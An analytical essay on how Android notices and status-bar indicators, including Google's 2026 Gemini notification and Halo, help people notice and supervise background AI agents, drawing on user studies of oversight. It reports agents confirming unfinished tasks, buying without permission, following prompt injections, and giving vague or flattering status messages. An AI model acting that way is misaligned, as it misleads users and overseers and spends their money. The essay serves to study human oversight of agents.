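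The pop-up disappeared after five seconds, so its success supports announcing the start of an activity prominently, not keeping a sign on the screen until the activity ends. It also conveyed what was happening better than the red webcam symbol did, possibly because it used words. The comparison is loose because Guerra's participants had learned about the pop-up beforehand, while Portnoff's had never seen the symbol. If words do help, the status-bar icon of a foreground-service notice is at a disadvantage because it has none.

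### A striped frame that many people did not take as a warning

People can also look straight at an indicator and miss its meaning. *Scan-and-Pay on Android is Dangerous* (Ulqinaku, Stefa and Mei, 2019) describes an attack on payments made by scanning a QR code on the recipient's phone. A malicious background app covers the recipient's code with the attacker's, so the money goes to the attacker. As a defence, the researchers altered Android to draw a yellow-and-black striped frame around anything a background app displays on top of another app.

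Ninety people at a university campus took part in a test of the frame. Each used a Samsung phone that was already running the malicious app, opened a Bitcoin wallet as if to receive a payment, and saw the attacker's code inside the striped frame. The frame did not alert 36% of them to the attack.

Most participants probably saw the frame, since its stripes surrounded the code they had opened. In interviews afterwards, some said they had not connected it with security. The figure therefore mostly measures whether participants understood the frame. Ulqinaku and colleagues concluded that users would need training in how such overlays work before the frame could protect them properly.

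The finding that 64% were alerted is harder to interpret, because the paper does not define "alerted" and describes no comparison group that saw the false code without a frame. Some people might have become suspicious without the frame, especially since a researcher had just handed them a phone and asked them to try a payment. The sample was also very young, with 78 of the 90 participants aged 20 to 25.

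Android drew the stripes, so the malicious app could not tone them down or hide them the way developers had with their foreground-service notices. That ensured the first step and probably the second, but about a third of people still did not draw the right conclusion.

### What logs from phones can measure

A VPN's notice may stay on a phone for months, but laboratory sessions last only an hour or so. Records from people's own phones could show whether they stop noticing such a notice over time. *A Systematic Survey on Android API Usage for Data-Driven Analytics with Smartphones* (Lee, Park and Lee, 2022) reviews research that uses Android's programming interfaces to collect this kind of data. An app can log which other apps a person opens, what they tap and when a notification changes.

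A log of drawer openings, taps and dismissals measures quite well whether a notice was visible and whether the user acted on it. The two steps in between, whether the user noticed and understood it, can only be guessed from the log. Someone who opens the drawer to read a message may not look at any of the other entries.

Field studies of how quickly people deal with notifications need to analyze ongoing ones separately. Before Android 13, a foreground-service notice usually disappeared only when the work finished. If a researcher averaged how long a music player's notice stayed up with how long people took to dismiss messages, the result would partly measure how long they listened to music. Such a study is therefore useful here only if it reports whether it counted ongoing notifications.

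Patsakis and Alepis cite a 2014 study in which people received an average of 63.5 notifications a day, mostly from messaging apps and email. They don't report a separate figure for ongoing notices or how soon people saw any of the notifications. Still, the average gives an idea of how much a silent, unchanging entry competes with in the notification drawer.

### Keeping track of an agent while doing something else

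Someone who gives an agent a job knows that it is running, at least at first, but they need to notice when it finishes, gets stuck or goes wrong. The recent experiments on this all used agents that work on computers, which have far more room for an indicator than phones do.

*Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing an agent notice. The researchers first talked to or surveyed 18 people who used AI tools or studied agents. Twelve described switching to other work while a tool ran. Some of them kept switching back to check on it because it gave little sign of progress, while others came back long after it had finished or got stuck.

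The researchers then built a small window that stays on top of other windows. It shows a one-sentence summary of what the agent is doing, a picture of the agent's screen and a colour that shows how well the agent is doing. A separate AI model compares screenshots from before and after each action to judge whether the action worked. The window is normally green. It turns yellow after more than three failed actions in a row, orange after more than six and red after more than eight, at which point the system pauses the agent.

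In the experiment, 30 people answered arithmetic questions while an agent filled in a spreadsheet. They did better overall with Sidekick than when they worked alone or got text updates in a chat or side window. The gain came from the spreadsheet, where people intervened in time when the agent made mistakes, and their arithmetic did not get worse.

The comparison with the side window is the most informative, because both signs stayed in view while people worked. It suggests that an indicator works better if it changes when the user needs to act, and that being visible is not enough. But the colours were only one of several differences. Sidekick also gave people a spoken summary with screenshots when they returned to the agent. It paused a failing agent automatically too, so some of the benefit may not have depended on people noticing anything. The experiment measured the final step, action,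 by the quality of the finished spreadsheet.

### What people miss even when they are watching

Other experiments asked people to supervise an agent or check its work, so participants already knew it was running. The experiments measured whether people understood what the agent was doing and corrected it.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied "dark patterns", web designs that trick people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box to share their data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, on eight others. They supervised it by watching recordings, and could pause the video or skip the rest if they disagreed with what it was doing.

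Supervised runs avoided the trick more often than people working alone for 10 of the 16 dark patterns, equally often for 4, and less often for 2. The paper counts the ties as improvements and so reports an improvement in 14 of 16. For settings a website had preselected, avoidance rose from 33% when people worked alone to 80% in supervised runs. Yet people were slightly less aware of the tricks when supervising. They reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did themselves.

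People sometimes stopped tricks they had not identified, because they tended to step in at the first sign of unexpected behaviour, for example when Operator did not scroll through the terms and conditions. They also almost always checked its work when it asked for confirmation, such as before placing an order. The rest of the time, they mostly accepted what it did. Several looked only at the product it had selected, and one said, "I did not even see other ones."

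The result for each trick comes from about eleven people. Participants could also skip a recording without extra work, whereas someone who stops a real agent has to finish the job themselves, so the participants may have been unusually willing to intervene.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that an automatic check caught in two others, and had a fault that the check missed in the remaining two. The researchers warned participants beforehand that the check covered only basic functions.

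Participants easily identified the faults when the check failed. When it passed, they found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 tasks. In the 43 tasks where the fault remained, they were usually still confident in the code, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of them. People who fixed the fault spent nearly twice as long on the task, though some of that time must have gone into the repair.

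A failed check made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came in the very next task, but only 1 of 11 that came after an intervening task with correct code. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied in difficulty, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for that. If the result holds up, one uneventful task was enough to undo the effect of a warning, and an agent notice that looks the same through weeks of successful work would probably not keep its user alert.

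Giving supervisors more information does not necessarily help either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using Magentic-UI, an agent system that displays its plan, a description of every action and screenshots. In the first study, people ran three jobs at once, and many of the results were wrong, including 10 of 12 calculations of how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. One participant believed a log entry saying that the agent had added three items to a food order, but there were only two in the cart.

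For the third study, the researchers designed a clearer display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With only twelve participants, the study can't rule out a modest gain in accuracy. The rise in misplaced confidence is still a warning for designers of agent notices, because a tidy summary may increase users' trust in an agent more than it helps them catch its errors.

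### When people step in

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) gives several reasons why people interrupt an agent that is using the web. They correct its mistakes, help it when it keeps repeating a useless action, and sometimes take over before it makes an error they could not undo. They also step in when the agent goes against a preference they had not thought to mention. For example, someone who asks for toothpaste may only realise that the brand matters when the agent starts to choose the wrong one.

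In most of these cases, the person has to see what the agent is doing. A notice showing only that a named agent is running would let them stop it, but would not give them a reason to.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found that people who had experienced particular kinds of agent failure rated those failures as more noticeable than did people who only thought them plausible. Those ratings were opinions about noticing, and Portnoff and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they measured whether people noticed a webcam's indicator. Of 24 people whose own webcam had once come on unexpectedly, 5 noticed the indicator during the computer task, compared with 81 of 143 who had never had this happen. The researchers suspected that another factor explained the difference, perhaps that people who cover their cameras at home pay less attention to the light.

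Some designers now want agents to demand less attention. Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Calm Agent*, argue that people should be able to forget about a background task and return to it easily when they choose. In their desktop prototype, each task has a small label at the edge of the screen that shows its status and a main control such as "pause". If nothing needs attention, the label fades to half transparency after three seconds. A question from the agent stays on display until the user reads or dismisses it.

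This position paper gives worked examples and does not measure whether people notice the labels. It draws on a model of visual attention in which people look at something more often if it stands out, takes little effort to check, is likely to have changed and matters to what they are doing. A permanent notice with fixed wording is unlikely to have changed, which may be why Sidekick's changing colours worked better than a steady supply of text. Fading the label makes sense for background music, where missing it does no harm. It is riskier when an agent is spending money, because anyone who looked away for a few seconds would find the label already faded.

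## 2026: the notices that phone agents show

The agents in the supervision experiments all ran on computers. In February 2026, Google previewed screen automation on Android phones. This feature lets its assistant, Gemini, operate other apps, and Gemini shows a notification while it works. In May, Google announced a record of which apps each AI assistant has used, and Android Halo, a spot in the status bar for agents. An August test version of Android added an Agents page to Settings.

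| | Gemini's task notification | Android Halo | Agents page | Record of assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Public beta | Announced, release unconfirmed | In beta in August, release unconfirmed | Announced without a date |
| Who draws it | Android, using content from Google's app | Android, using an icon and text from the agent's app | Android | Android |
| Compulsory for every agent? | No known rule | No | Unclear | Unclear |
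| Can the user hide it? | Probably | Google was working on a switch in July | It stays out of sight until the user opens it | It stays out of sight until the user opens it |
| What the user can do | Watch, take over or stop the task | Open the agent's app | See which agents can act in apps | See which apps an assistant used in the last 24 hours |

### Ordering a pizza with Gemini

Google's *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026) announced screen automation for some food, grocery and ride-hailing apps in the United States and South Korea. By June, Google was gradually releasing the feature in beta to adults with certain Pixel 10 and Galaxy S26 phones.

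Suppose a user holds down the power button and asks Gemini to order a pizza. According to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, Gemini uses a connected app, one with a direct link to Gemini, if that can do the job. Otherwise it uses screen automation, which needs the user's permission. The user can always allow it, decide each time or never allow it. Gemini may ask for more details and show the user a plan to confirm.

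Gemini then opens the delivery app in a virtual window, separate from what is on the user's screen, and works through the menus there. It continues even if the user closes the chat. A notification has two buttons, "View progress" and "Stop task". "View progress" opens a live view of the virtual window, where the user can tap "Take control" and finish the task by hand.

Gemini hands the task back to the user for the last step, such as placing the order. In Google's February example of a pizza order, a notification headed "Finish up your task" has a button that opens the delivery app. If the user ignores the notification, the order may not be placed.

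Gemini may also pause and ask the user to take control when an app needs a password or payment details. Google says that Gemini "aims to" ask for confirmation before it sends a message or changes a delivery address. When these pauses work, they protect a user who has not looked at the notification, because Gemini waits for an answer.

Google says an automation starts with the user's command and stops when the task is finished, so Gemini's notice resembles those of CommonsWare's first group of foreground services, which complete a single transaction and disappear. The user already knows Gemini is running, so the notice is useful because it leads to the live view.

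The live view matters because Gemini's own account of its work may be wrong. Google warns that Gemini might add the wrong quantity of an item, buy something without permission or confirm that a task is done when it is not. It might also follow malicious instructions hidden in an app or a message (prompt injection). In the live view, users can compare the delivery app's actual screen with what they asked for.

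Google tells users that monitoring their tasks is "the most important way to protect against risk", and that they are responsible for Gemini's mistakes, including unexpected purchases. But it also promotes screen automation as a way to keep using the phone while Gemini works. The Sidekick experiment suggests that people can do both at once if the indicator changes when they need to act, but Google does not appear to have published a similar test of Gemini's notification.

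The notification also covers only screen automation, which is one of the ways Gemini acts. McCullough (2026), in *The Intelligent OS*, described a second method, AppFunctions, in which an app offers functions for an agent to use directly. Gemini can find a user's cat photos in Samsung Gallery this way without operating the app's screen. McCullough promised progress notifications and a live view for screen automation, but did not mention them for AppFunctions. Connected apps also have separate settings, so turning off screen automation does not stop Gemini from acting through connected apps.

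McCullough said Google was building its automation framework for "AI agents and assistants" in general and hoped to bring it to more phone makers with Android 17. Google does not appear to have said whether other companies' agents will have to show the same notification.

### Can the user remove a Live Update?

Gemini's notification is a Live Update, a prominent form of ongoing notification that Google added in Android 16 to show a task's progress. An app has to request this treatment from the system. According to Android Developers, the system grants it if the notification has the required characteristics and the user has not turned off Live Updates for that app.

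Android 17 also lets developers label parts of a notification as safe (generally shown in green), cautionary (yellow or orange) or dangerous (red). A Live Update could change colour when an agent ran into a problem, much as Sidekick's window did. But the agent's own app would choose the label, whereas Sidekick had a separate model check the agent's work. It is unclear whether Gemini uses these colours.

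A user who turns off Live Updates for an app removes the prominent treatment, which presumably leaves an ordinary notification in the drawer. Google does not appear to have documented whether users can swipe away Gemini's notification during a task. They probably can, because none of Android 14's exceptions for ongoing notifications covers agents, but Google could have given its own app the hidden exemption it reserves for the system.

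The task would probably continue after the user swiped the notice away, as a foreground service does. They would lose the most convenient stop button but could still return to the chat and tap "Stop response", then "Stop task". That is easy if they remember the task, but harder if they swiped the notice away because they had forgotten what it was for.

Android lets an app respond when the user dismisses its notification, so developers could make an agent pause and ask whether to go on. There is no sign that Gemini does this.

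### Android Halo

Google announced Halo at its I/O developer conference in May 2026. In *Stay in sync with your agent with Android Halo*, Google said that a subtle sign would appear at the top of the screen, visible from any app, when an agent takes on a task, enters live mode or sends the user a message. Halo would arrive "later this year" and work with Gemini Spark, Google's agent for background tasks, and with "other supported agents".

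In an interview covered by Sharma (2026) in *Google shares more details about Android Halo and how it'll work*, Sameer Samat, Google's president of Android, said that the user's "agent of choice" would be able to ask questions and get input in Halo, as well as give updates and show results. The user could also minimise an agent's virtual window to Halo. An agent would not be able to leave that window to use other apps.

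In July, Android Authority's *Worried about status bar clutter with Android Halo* (2026) reported that the Halo icon in an early test version of Android depended on an unannounced feature called "Agent Task". Google has since published instructions for developers on Agent Task. The instructions do not use the name Halo, so the connection rests on Android Authority's reading of the code, but Google's description of the feature closely matches Android Authority's.

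An agent's app calls setAgentTask() to ask Android to show the agent's status. According to Google's *StatusBarManager*, the user must have authorised the app, and Android carries out requests on a "best effort basis". If several requests arrive at the same time, the last one takes effect. Google does not explain what the user would see if two agents were working at once.

The app can send an icon, a short message or both. According to Google's *AgentTaskState*, the app supplies the icon and Android tints it to suit the status bar. The icon can be animated, but Android may stop the animation early or limit how often it repeats to save battery. Tapping the icon opens the agent's app on phones that support this. Google describes no stop button for the icon or the messages, so a user who wants to end a task would have to look for one in the app or its notification.

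Messages appear briefly and may cover the icon. Google's *AgentTaskEvent* warns developers that Android may not show a message if the app sends too many in a short time, if the status bar is hidden or if something more critical needs the space. Someone watching a full-screen video could miss a message that their agent had bought the wrong ticket, so an agent that needs an answer should not rely on Halo alone.

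Agent Task also makes the agent's app responsible for keeping the icon accurate. According to Google's *AgentTaskUpdate*, an icon stays in place until the app sends another. The agent will therefore still appear busy if the app finishes a job without sending an update, or idle if the app starts one without doing so. A foreground-service notice is more reliable in this respect because Android itself removes it when the service ends.

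Each app must also supply a default icon, which Android does not animate, to represent the agent when it has no task to report. The presence of an icon therefore does not mean that an agent is working. Users have to tell the default icon from the working one, and once an animation has stopped, how easily they can do this depends on how different the developer made the two images.

### Hiding the Halo icon

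The test version that Android Authority examined in July contained text for a switch labelled "Show assistant agent in status bar", but the switch did not work yet. By the end of August, users of a later beta could hide individual status-bar icons, according to Android Authority's *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 gives your status bar more breathing space* (2026). It is unclear whether they could hide the Halo icon.

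An agent that uses both Halo and a notification would normally put two icons in the status bar, so Google lets the app hide the notification's icon and its visual alerts. Google's *Class android.app.Notification* (2026), a list of changes generated on 28 August, includes both options.

This could leave a user who turned off Halo with no icon at all, but Google seems to have allowed for that. According to Android Developers, the option to hide the notification's icon works only for apps that can set agent tasks, and apps need the user's authorisation to do so. If the planned switch withdraws that authorisation, the notification's icon should come back. Foreground-service notices had no such fallback until Android 4.3.

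### Has Google released Halo?

Halo was not available on 31 August, when *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (Mehta, 2026) described the latest beta of Android 17's second quarterly update, QPR2. Google released the finished update on 10 November (Bonggolto, *Android 17 QPR2 is here*, 2026).

On the same day, Google brought Gemini Intelligence, its set of AI features for more powerful phones, to the Pixel 10. The features in the headline and summary of *Pixel 10 with Gemini Intelligence, custom widgets, and more* (Fajardo, 2026) did not include Halo. This would have been a natural time to launch it, because Google had said in May that Halo would have additional capabilities on phones with Gemini Intelligence. On 1 December, *Android's December Drop is rolling out now* (Diaz, 2026) highlighted a way to share by tapping phones together and a feature called Family Group,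 but not Halo.

It is unclear whether anyone outside Google's test programmes had Halo by early December 2026. Google could have released a minor feature without news coverage, and it sometimes includes code in an update before turning it on.

### Triggs's reservations

Robert Triggs of Android Authority was "somewhat optimistic" that Halo would help people keep track of their agents, but he had several worries. In *The more we learn about Android Halo, the more worried I become*, Triggs (2026) argued that even for people who seldom use AI, a status bar icon would be "a constant reminder to engage". Google would also prefer them to engage with its own AI rather than anyone else's.

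The default icon partly supports the first worry. If it stays in the status bar while the agent is idle, it doesn't show the user whether the agent is active, and it serves mainly as a shortcut to the agent's app or an advertisement for it. The planned switch would fix this only for users who find it.

Triggs's second worry was that Google had not documented how users could choose another company's agent, or what technical or contractual conditions such an agent would have to meet. At the time, Gemini Spark was available only to subscribers paying $99.99 a month, so the choice of agents mattered for price as well as competition. Triggs also doubted that Google would give rival agents the same access to apps such as Gmail and Calendar.

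The instructions that Google published in August partly answer this. They give developers a technical way to use the status bar, provided the user authorises it. It is still unclear whether Google will also have to approve each agent. If it does, agents that Google rejects might still run on the phone without appearing in Halo, and users might have more reason to watch those agents than the approved ones.

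The questions Triggs considered most important were how much sensitive information agents would be able to access, how long companies would keep it and whether users could erase what an agent had learned from their email. Users cannot answer these questions by looking at Halo, because it shows what an agent is doing now and not what it has already read.

### The two pages that users have to open

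Mehta found the Agents page in Settings, under "Security & privacy" > "Privacy controls". The page was meant to list "agents that can access info or take actions within apps", but on the test phone it listed none and showed a suggestion to install one. Mehta took the wording to mean that the page would cover other companies' agents as well as Google's. It is unclear whether the page was in the version of QPR2 that Google released in November.

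By that description, the page lists agents that can act, whether or not they are currently doing anything. It would help a user check which apps have this power, perhaps after lending the phone to someone. The active apps list would be more useful for spotting an agent while it is acting, because it shows only apps with a service running at that moment.

The record of assistants will be part of the Privacy Dashboard, which Google introduced in Android 12 to show what data each app has used. Android Authority's *Android will soon show what AI assistants are doing on your phone* reported Google's promise in May that the dashboard would list the AI assistants active over the past day and the apps each had used. Google gave no date, and Mehta reported at the end of August that the new version was not out yet. By then, Google had started logging data leaving Private Compute Core, the part of Android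 that supports AI processing on the phone.

Such a record would help with tasks that finish before anyone looks at the phone. A user who found an unexpected charge could check whether an assistant had used a shopping app overnight. But the promised record would list only the assistant and the app, so the user would still have to open the app to see what the assistant had bought. The entry would disappear after 24 hours, and many people would not notice a wrong order until it arrived.

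The record's reliability will depend on where Android gets the information. Android could log an agent's actions itself when it runs the virtual window, as it does with foreground services for the active apps list. If it relied on agents to report their own activity, they could leave things out, as they can with Halo. Google has not said which method it will use.

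## What the record predicts for agent notices, and where the comparison fails

Android's history with foreground services suggests five things about agent notices. Some will be empty or vague, and users will hide any that stay up all day. Lists and logs will partly replace notices. Limits on what agents can do will restrain them more than notices will, and notices with buttons people want will last longest. These are inferences from how developers, users and Google have behaved since 2009, and Google has not endorsed them. They are less reliable where phone agents differ from background services, which they do in some important ways.

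### How an agent differs from a background service

A foreground service mostly drains memory and battery power, and does so slowly. An app that has run needlessly for a few hours has usually done little harm, and the user can stop it without losing anything. An agent can do serious harm in a few seconds, for example by buying the wrong train ticket or sending a message to the wrong person, and pressing Stop afterwards doesn't undo it.

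An agent's mistakes can also affect people who never see the phone. *Google just made its best Gemini agent free* (Bonggolto, 2026) reports that in November Google began letting people use Gemini for free to shop, call businesses and manage their day. Restaurant staff who get a call from Gemini can't see an icon on the caller's phone.

Other differences favour the agent notice. In *Android's Agentic Future*, its security principles for Gemini on Android, Google promises that Gemini starts to automate a task only when the user tells it to. The notice therefore need not reveal a program the user knew nothing about, which was the most useful thing the Android 4.3 notice did. A task such as ordering a pizza is also short, so its notice should disappear before the user gets tired of it. An agent's notice can also change with each step, for instance by naming the shop it has opened and then the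 items in the basket, whereas a VPN's may read the same all day.

These advantages may shrink as agents take on longer jobs. Samat, Google's president of Android, already speaks of "the task or tasks you have in your queue", as Sharma reported. OpenAI's always-on agent, Dots, carries out tasks without the user keeping the ChatGPT app active. *ChatGPT is eyeing Gemini's job on Android* (Mehta and AssembleDebug, 2026) describes unreleased code that may let people use Dots while their phone is locked. OpenAI may never release that feature. But someone who sets up a weekly grocery order in March could easily have forgotten it by June, and would then need the notice to learn that an agent was running at all.

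Android may also be unable to detect some of what an agent does. It can remove a foreground-service notice at the right time because it runs the service itself. Triggs noted that Gemini can connect to OpenTable and Instacart through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking AI systems to outside tools. Gemini could presumably order groceries this way without opening a shopping app on the phone. Android would then have no app window to monitor, and any notice would depend on what Gemini reported about its own activity.

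Finally, Google now has an agent of its own, whereas in 2013 it was mostly policing other developers' apps. It later exempted system apps from the Stop button because, as Park explained, stopping them could be risky. A phone maker could use the same argument to exempt a built-in agent, although users may have more reason to stop an agent than a clock app.

### Two hundred notices for one mistake

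Suppose someone gives an agent 10 tasks a day, and 1 task in 200 goes wrong in a way they would want to stop. Both figures are assumptions chosen for simple arithmetic. If every task produces a notice, only 1 notice in 200 matters, or one every 20 days on average. A user who opened the live view every time would find nothing to stop in the other 199 tasks.

Present-day agents may well make more mistakes than this. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) tested six open-source models on screens recorded from people's own phones. On average, the models' success rate was about 5 percentage points lower on screens with items particular to that user. In one case, an agent tapped the name of a shop instead of "Track package". Many wrong taps do no harm, so the study does not show how often a person would need to step in.

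Now suppose that a separate program checks the agent's work and raises an alarm when a task seems to be going wrong. The alarm goes off in 90% of bad tasks and 2% of good ones. Over 200 days, the agent does 2,000 tasks, of which 10 are bad. The alarm goes off in 9 of the bad tasks and about 40 of the good ones, so about 18% of the 49 alarms are for bad tasks.

The alarm requires far less attention than the notice, even though it is wrong four times out of five. If each check takes 30 seconds (another assumption), responding to every alarm takes about 25 minutes over the 200 days. Checking all 2,000 tasks would take nearly 17 hours, and hardly anyone would do it.

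The alarm's reliability also depends on how good the agent is. The table shows the same alarm at different rates of tasks going wrong, with nothing else changed.

| Tasks that go wrong | Bad tasks in 2,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 100 | 90 | 38 | 70% |
| 1 in 200 | 10 | 9 | 40 | 18% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1 | 0.9 | 40 | 2% |

As the agent improves, there are fewer mistakes to catch but just as many false alarms. Users would have good reason to ignore the alarm, even though the remaining mistakes could be just as serious. If 1 task in 200 is bad, the alarm would have to go off in fewer than about 0.45% of good tasks for more than half of all alarms to be correct. Designers could also limit the alarm to tasks that spend money or contact other people. This might not make each alarm more reliable, but there would be fewer of them, and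 each would concern something worth checking.

The alarm still misses one bad task in the 200 days. By then the user may have stopped watching the agent, taking the alarm's silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people were usually confident in faulty code that had passed an automatic check. A confirmation step before each purchase would give the user another chance to catch the mistake, whether or not the alarm went off.

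### Arguments for and against a permanent sign

Google has given two reasons for showing an indicator at the top of the screen. One is communication. Samat argues that Halo's fixed place in the status bar saves the user from going back to the agent's app for every question or result. IT Brief New Zealand, a technology news site, similarly argued that the user may need occasional updates as well as a final answer when an agent is comparing options or working through a series of steps, and that a persistent element in the status bar gives Android a standard way to deliver them.

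Google's other reason is supervision. In its security principles, Google promises that when a user leaves Gemini's live view, a chip (a small label) will stay in the status bar at the top of the screen, and the user will not be able to remove it. Google says this makes it "always clear" when Gemini is running. Android 14 generally lets users swipe away most ongoing notifications, so Google seems to have made an exception for Gemini. It is unclear whether the exception also covers the full entry in the notification drawer.

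Only the second reason calls for a sign that stays up throughout the task. An agent could show a question when it arises and display nothing the rest of the time. *Calm Agent*, by Jin and colleagues, proposes something close to this, with labels that fade unless something needs attention. Triggs's complaint about being constantly reminded to use AI also applies mainly to a permanent sign.

Researchers have tried several other ways to involve people at the right moment. Tang and colleagues reviewed designs that use pop-ups, split screens where the user can approve or reject the agent's actions, and tools for planning a task together. One of these designs, CowPilot, has a web agent ask for help when it gets stuck, which improved the agent's overall performance.

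But an agent can ask for help only if it detects that something is wrong. If a misleading website has tricked it into choosing an expensive subscription, it may carry on without asking. Tang and colleagues noted that none of the work they reviewed examined how well people could oversee agents on hostile or deceptive screens. The best argument for a persistent notice is that the user can check on the agent at any time, without waiting for it to detect its own mistake. This works only if the notice leads to a view of what the agent is actually doing.

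The argument is weaker in practice because someone who sees the same chip ten times a day will seldom open the live view. A permanent sign lets the user check but gives them little reason to do so when it matters. An alarm provides that reason, so the two would work better together than alone.

### Some agents will supply vague notices

Until Android 4.3, an app could supply a notification with no icon and run a protected service without showing the user anything. Developers could also follow the rules with a message that told users almost nothing, such as Pushy's "App is running". Halo will allow similarly vague messages because the agent's app supplies both the icon and the message. A developer could send "Working on your task" every time, and some probably will, if only because it is less work. A precise message also makes mistakes easier to see. A user who reads "Adding 12 pizzas" is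 more likely to notice an error and step in than one who reads "Preparing your order".

A serious objection to this prediction is that agent companies have less reason to hide than the developers of 2013 did. Those developers were often concealing something users did not want on their screens. A company promoting an agent wants people to see it working, and may be more tempted to keep its icon on display when the agent is idle. Missing notices are therefore less likely than vague or flattering ones.

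Android could prevent some of this by writing part of the notice itself, as it did in 2013. It runs the virtual window Gemini works in, so it should be able to show which app is open there, though not whether Gemini has picked the right pizza.

Once several companies' agents use Halo, researchers could test the prediction by giving each agent the same tasks and comparing its messages with a recording of what it did. If nearly all the agents accurately named the app and the current step without a rule requiring it, the prediction would be wrong.

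### Users will hide notices that stay up all day

Android 8.0 didn't let users dismiss its "running in the background" notice. Within weeks, users had an app that hid it, and Android 8.1 added a setting to turn it off. The same is likely to happen with notices for agents that run for much of the day, because most of the time they too will show something the user already knows.

Google has already started work on the controls, including the switch for the Halo icon that Android Authority found in July. *Android 17 QPR2 Released for Pixel Devices!* (Tim, 2026) describes a new settings page in November's finished update, where users can show all notification icons, only those with priority, or none. Tim lists separate switches for the battery percentage and the mute and vibrate icons, but no switch for agents. Samsung and OnePlus had offered similar ways to hide icons earlier, according to Android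 Authority.

These controls only weakly support the prediction, because Google developed them before many people could have grown tired of agent notices and may simply think users should be able to tidy the status bar. It is also unclear whether choosing "none" removes the Gemini chip that Google says users cannot dismiss.

Users may eventually be able to have an agent hide notices for them. The ChatGPT code that Mehta and AssembleDebug examined requests notification access so that ChatGPT can pause, resume and skip music. This is the same permission used by the app that hid the Android 8 notice. Nothing in the code suggests that OpenAI plans to let ChatGPT hide notices, but "clear my notifications" is an obvious thing to ask an assistant.

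The main reason to doubt the prediction is that Android still keeps some notices in place, such as those for calls and media. Google could treat agents the same way, and it has a better argument for doing so than it had with smartwatch apps, because an agent can spend the user's money. The prediction would have failed if agents were running for several hours a day on millions of phones and, two years later, Google offered no way to hide their notices and few people had looked for one. If agents only do short tasks, the prediction will not have been fairly tested.

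### Lists and logs will take over part of the job

Android 13 made foreground-service notices easier to remove and added a list of active apps to compensate. For agents, Google announced a status-bar indicator and a record of past activity in the same month, then tested an Agents page in Settings. The record and the Agents page will probably matter more if users start to hide the indicator, because Google can then point out that the information is still on the phone.

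This would be less of a loss than it was with background services. Few people need to know which music player was running yesterday, but someone who finds an unexpected charge on their card would want to know what their agent had done. Android Authority argued that, as agents gain deeper access to apps, a log of their activity feels "less like an optional extra and more like a necessity". It also suggested the log might cover any company's assistant, since Google's announcement referred to "AI assistants" in general.

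A log can't stop an agent from sending a message, though. Google's log will also list only assistants and apps. If Gemini ordered groceries through its direct link to Instacart, the log might not show the order as app use. A log of purchases, messages and calls would be much more useful than a log of app names.

Google is making agents more visible while adding the logs, which counts against this prediction. Google says Halo will be visible from any screen, and no earlier notice for background work had a reserved place in the status bar. Android also had both a notice and a Running Services screen in 2009, and for years the screen did not displace the notice. The predicted shift will not have happened if, in 2029, agents' signs are still as hard to remove as Google says Gemini's chip is now, and people catch mistakes mainly through those signs.

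### Limits will restrain agents more than notices will

Compulsory notices did not stop developers from running foreground services that users had no need for, and Google gradually added permissions, declared purposes and time limits. With agents, Google has imposed limits from the start that do not depend on the user watching the status bar. It restricted the first version of screen automation to a few kinds of app. Under its security principles, Gemini can work only in apps the user allows and should ask for confirmation before making a purchase.

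Google is stricter still with other companies' agents. Android's Accessibility API, which is mainly for helping people with disabilities, lets an app read the screen and operate other apps. That also makes it a convenient way to build an agent. Google's Play policy bars apps from using it to "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions", but allows automation that follows a fixed script written by a person.

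In a preview of the policy wording that took effect on 28 January 2026, Google explained that such apps could change settings without permission, get around privacy controls and act without the user's knowledge or consent. A compulsory notice would have informed the user, at least on paper. Google chose a ban instead, which suggests it did not think disclosure was enough. The ban also disadvantages Gemini's competitors, so safety may not have been Google's only reason.

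Competition could weaken the limits on Gemini too. An agent that works in only a few apps and asks before every purchase is safer but less useful, and the unreleased ChatGPT code includes requests for permission to make calls and to read and send texts. If companies compete by asking for broader access, users may grant it once and forget about it. A limit on session length is the most speculative part of this prediction, because the limits Google has described for Gemini concern apps and purchases. A six-hour limit like Android 15's also would not affect an order that takes two minutes.

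An experiment could compare limits with notices. Researchers would give volunteers an agent and a small budget, and vary whether the volunteers saw a notice and whether the agent had to ask before spending. If the notice prevented more unwanted purchases than the requirement to ask, the prediction would be wrong. The experiment would need to last for weeks, because people may watch an agent closely on the first day and hardly at all by the twentieth.

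### Notices with useful buttons will last longest

Google exempted most music players' notifications from Android 13's permission rule and Android 14's swipe rule. People often use the buttons in these notifications, so they have a reason to want them on the screen. Other software can also use the controls. For example, ChatGPT's unreleased code uses them to skip a track.

By this reasoning, users are more likely to keep Gemini's task notification, which has buttons for watching or stopping a task, than the Halo icon, which only opens the agent's app. Users who want a tidy screen would lose less by hiding the icon.

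But media notices may have succeeded for reasons other than their buttons. People have usually chosen to play the music and can hear it playing, so the notice seldom seems intrusive. They also pause or skip songs many times a day, whereas in the worked example they would need to stop an agent only once every 20 days, so a stop button may not make them value the notice. Buttons for answering an agent's question or approving a purchase would probably get more use, and would bring the user back to the task while a decision could still change the result.

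Google could test whether useful buttons keep users from hiding a notice. It could show some users a notice with these buttons and other users a notice with only a status message, for tasks of the same length. If both groups hid their notices equally often after several months, useful buttons would not be enough to keep a notice on the screen.
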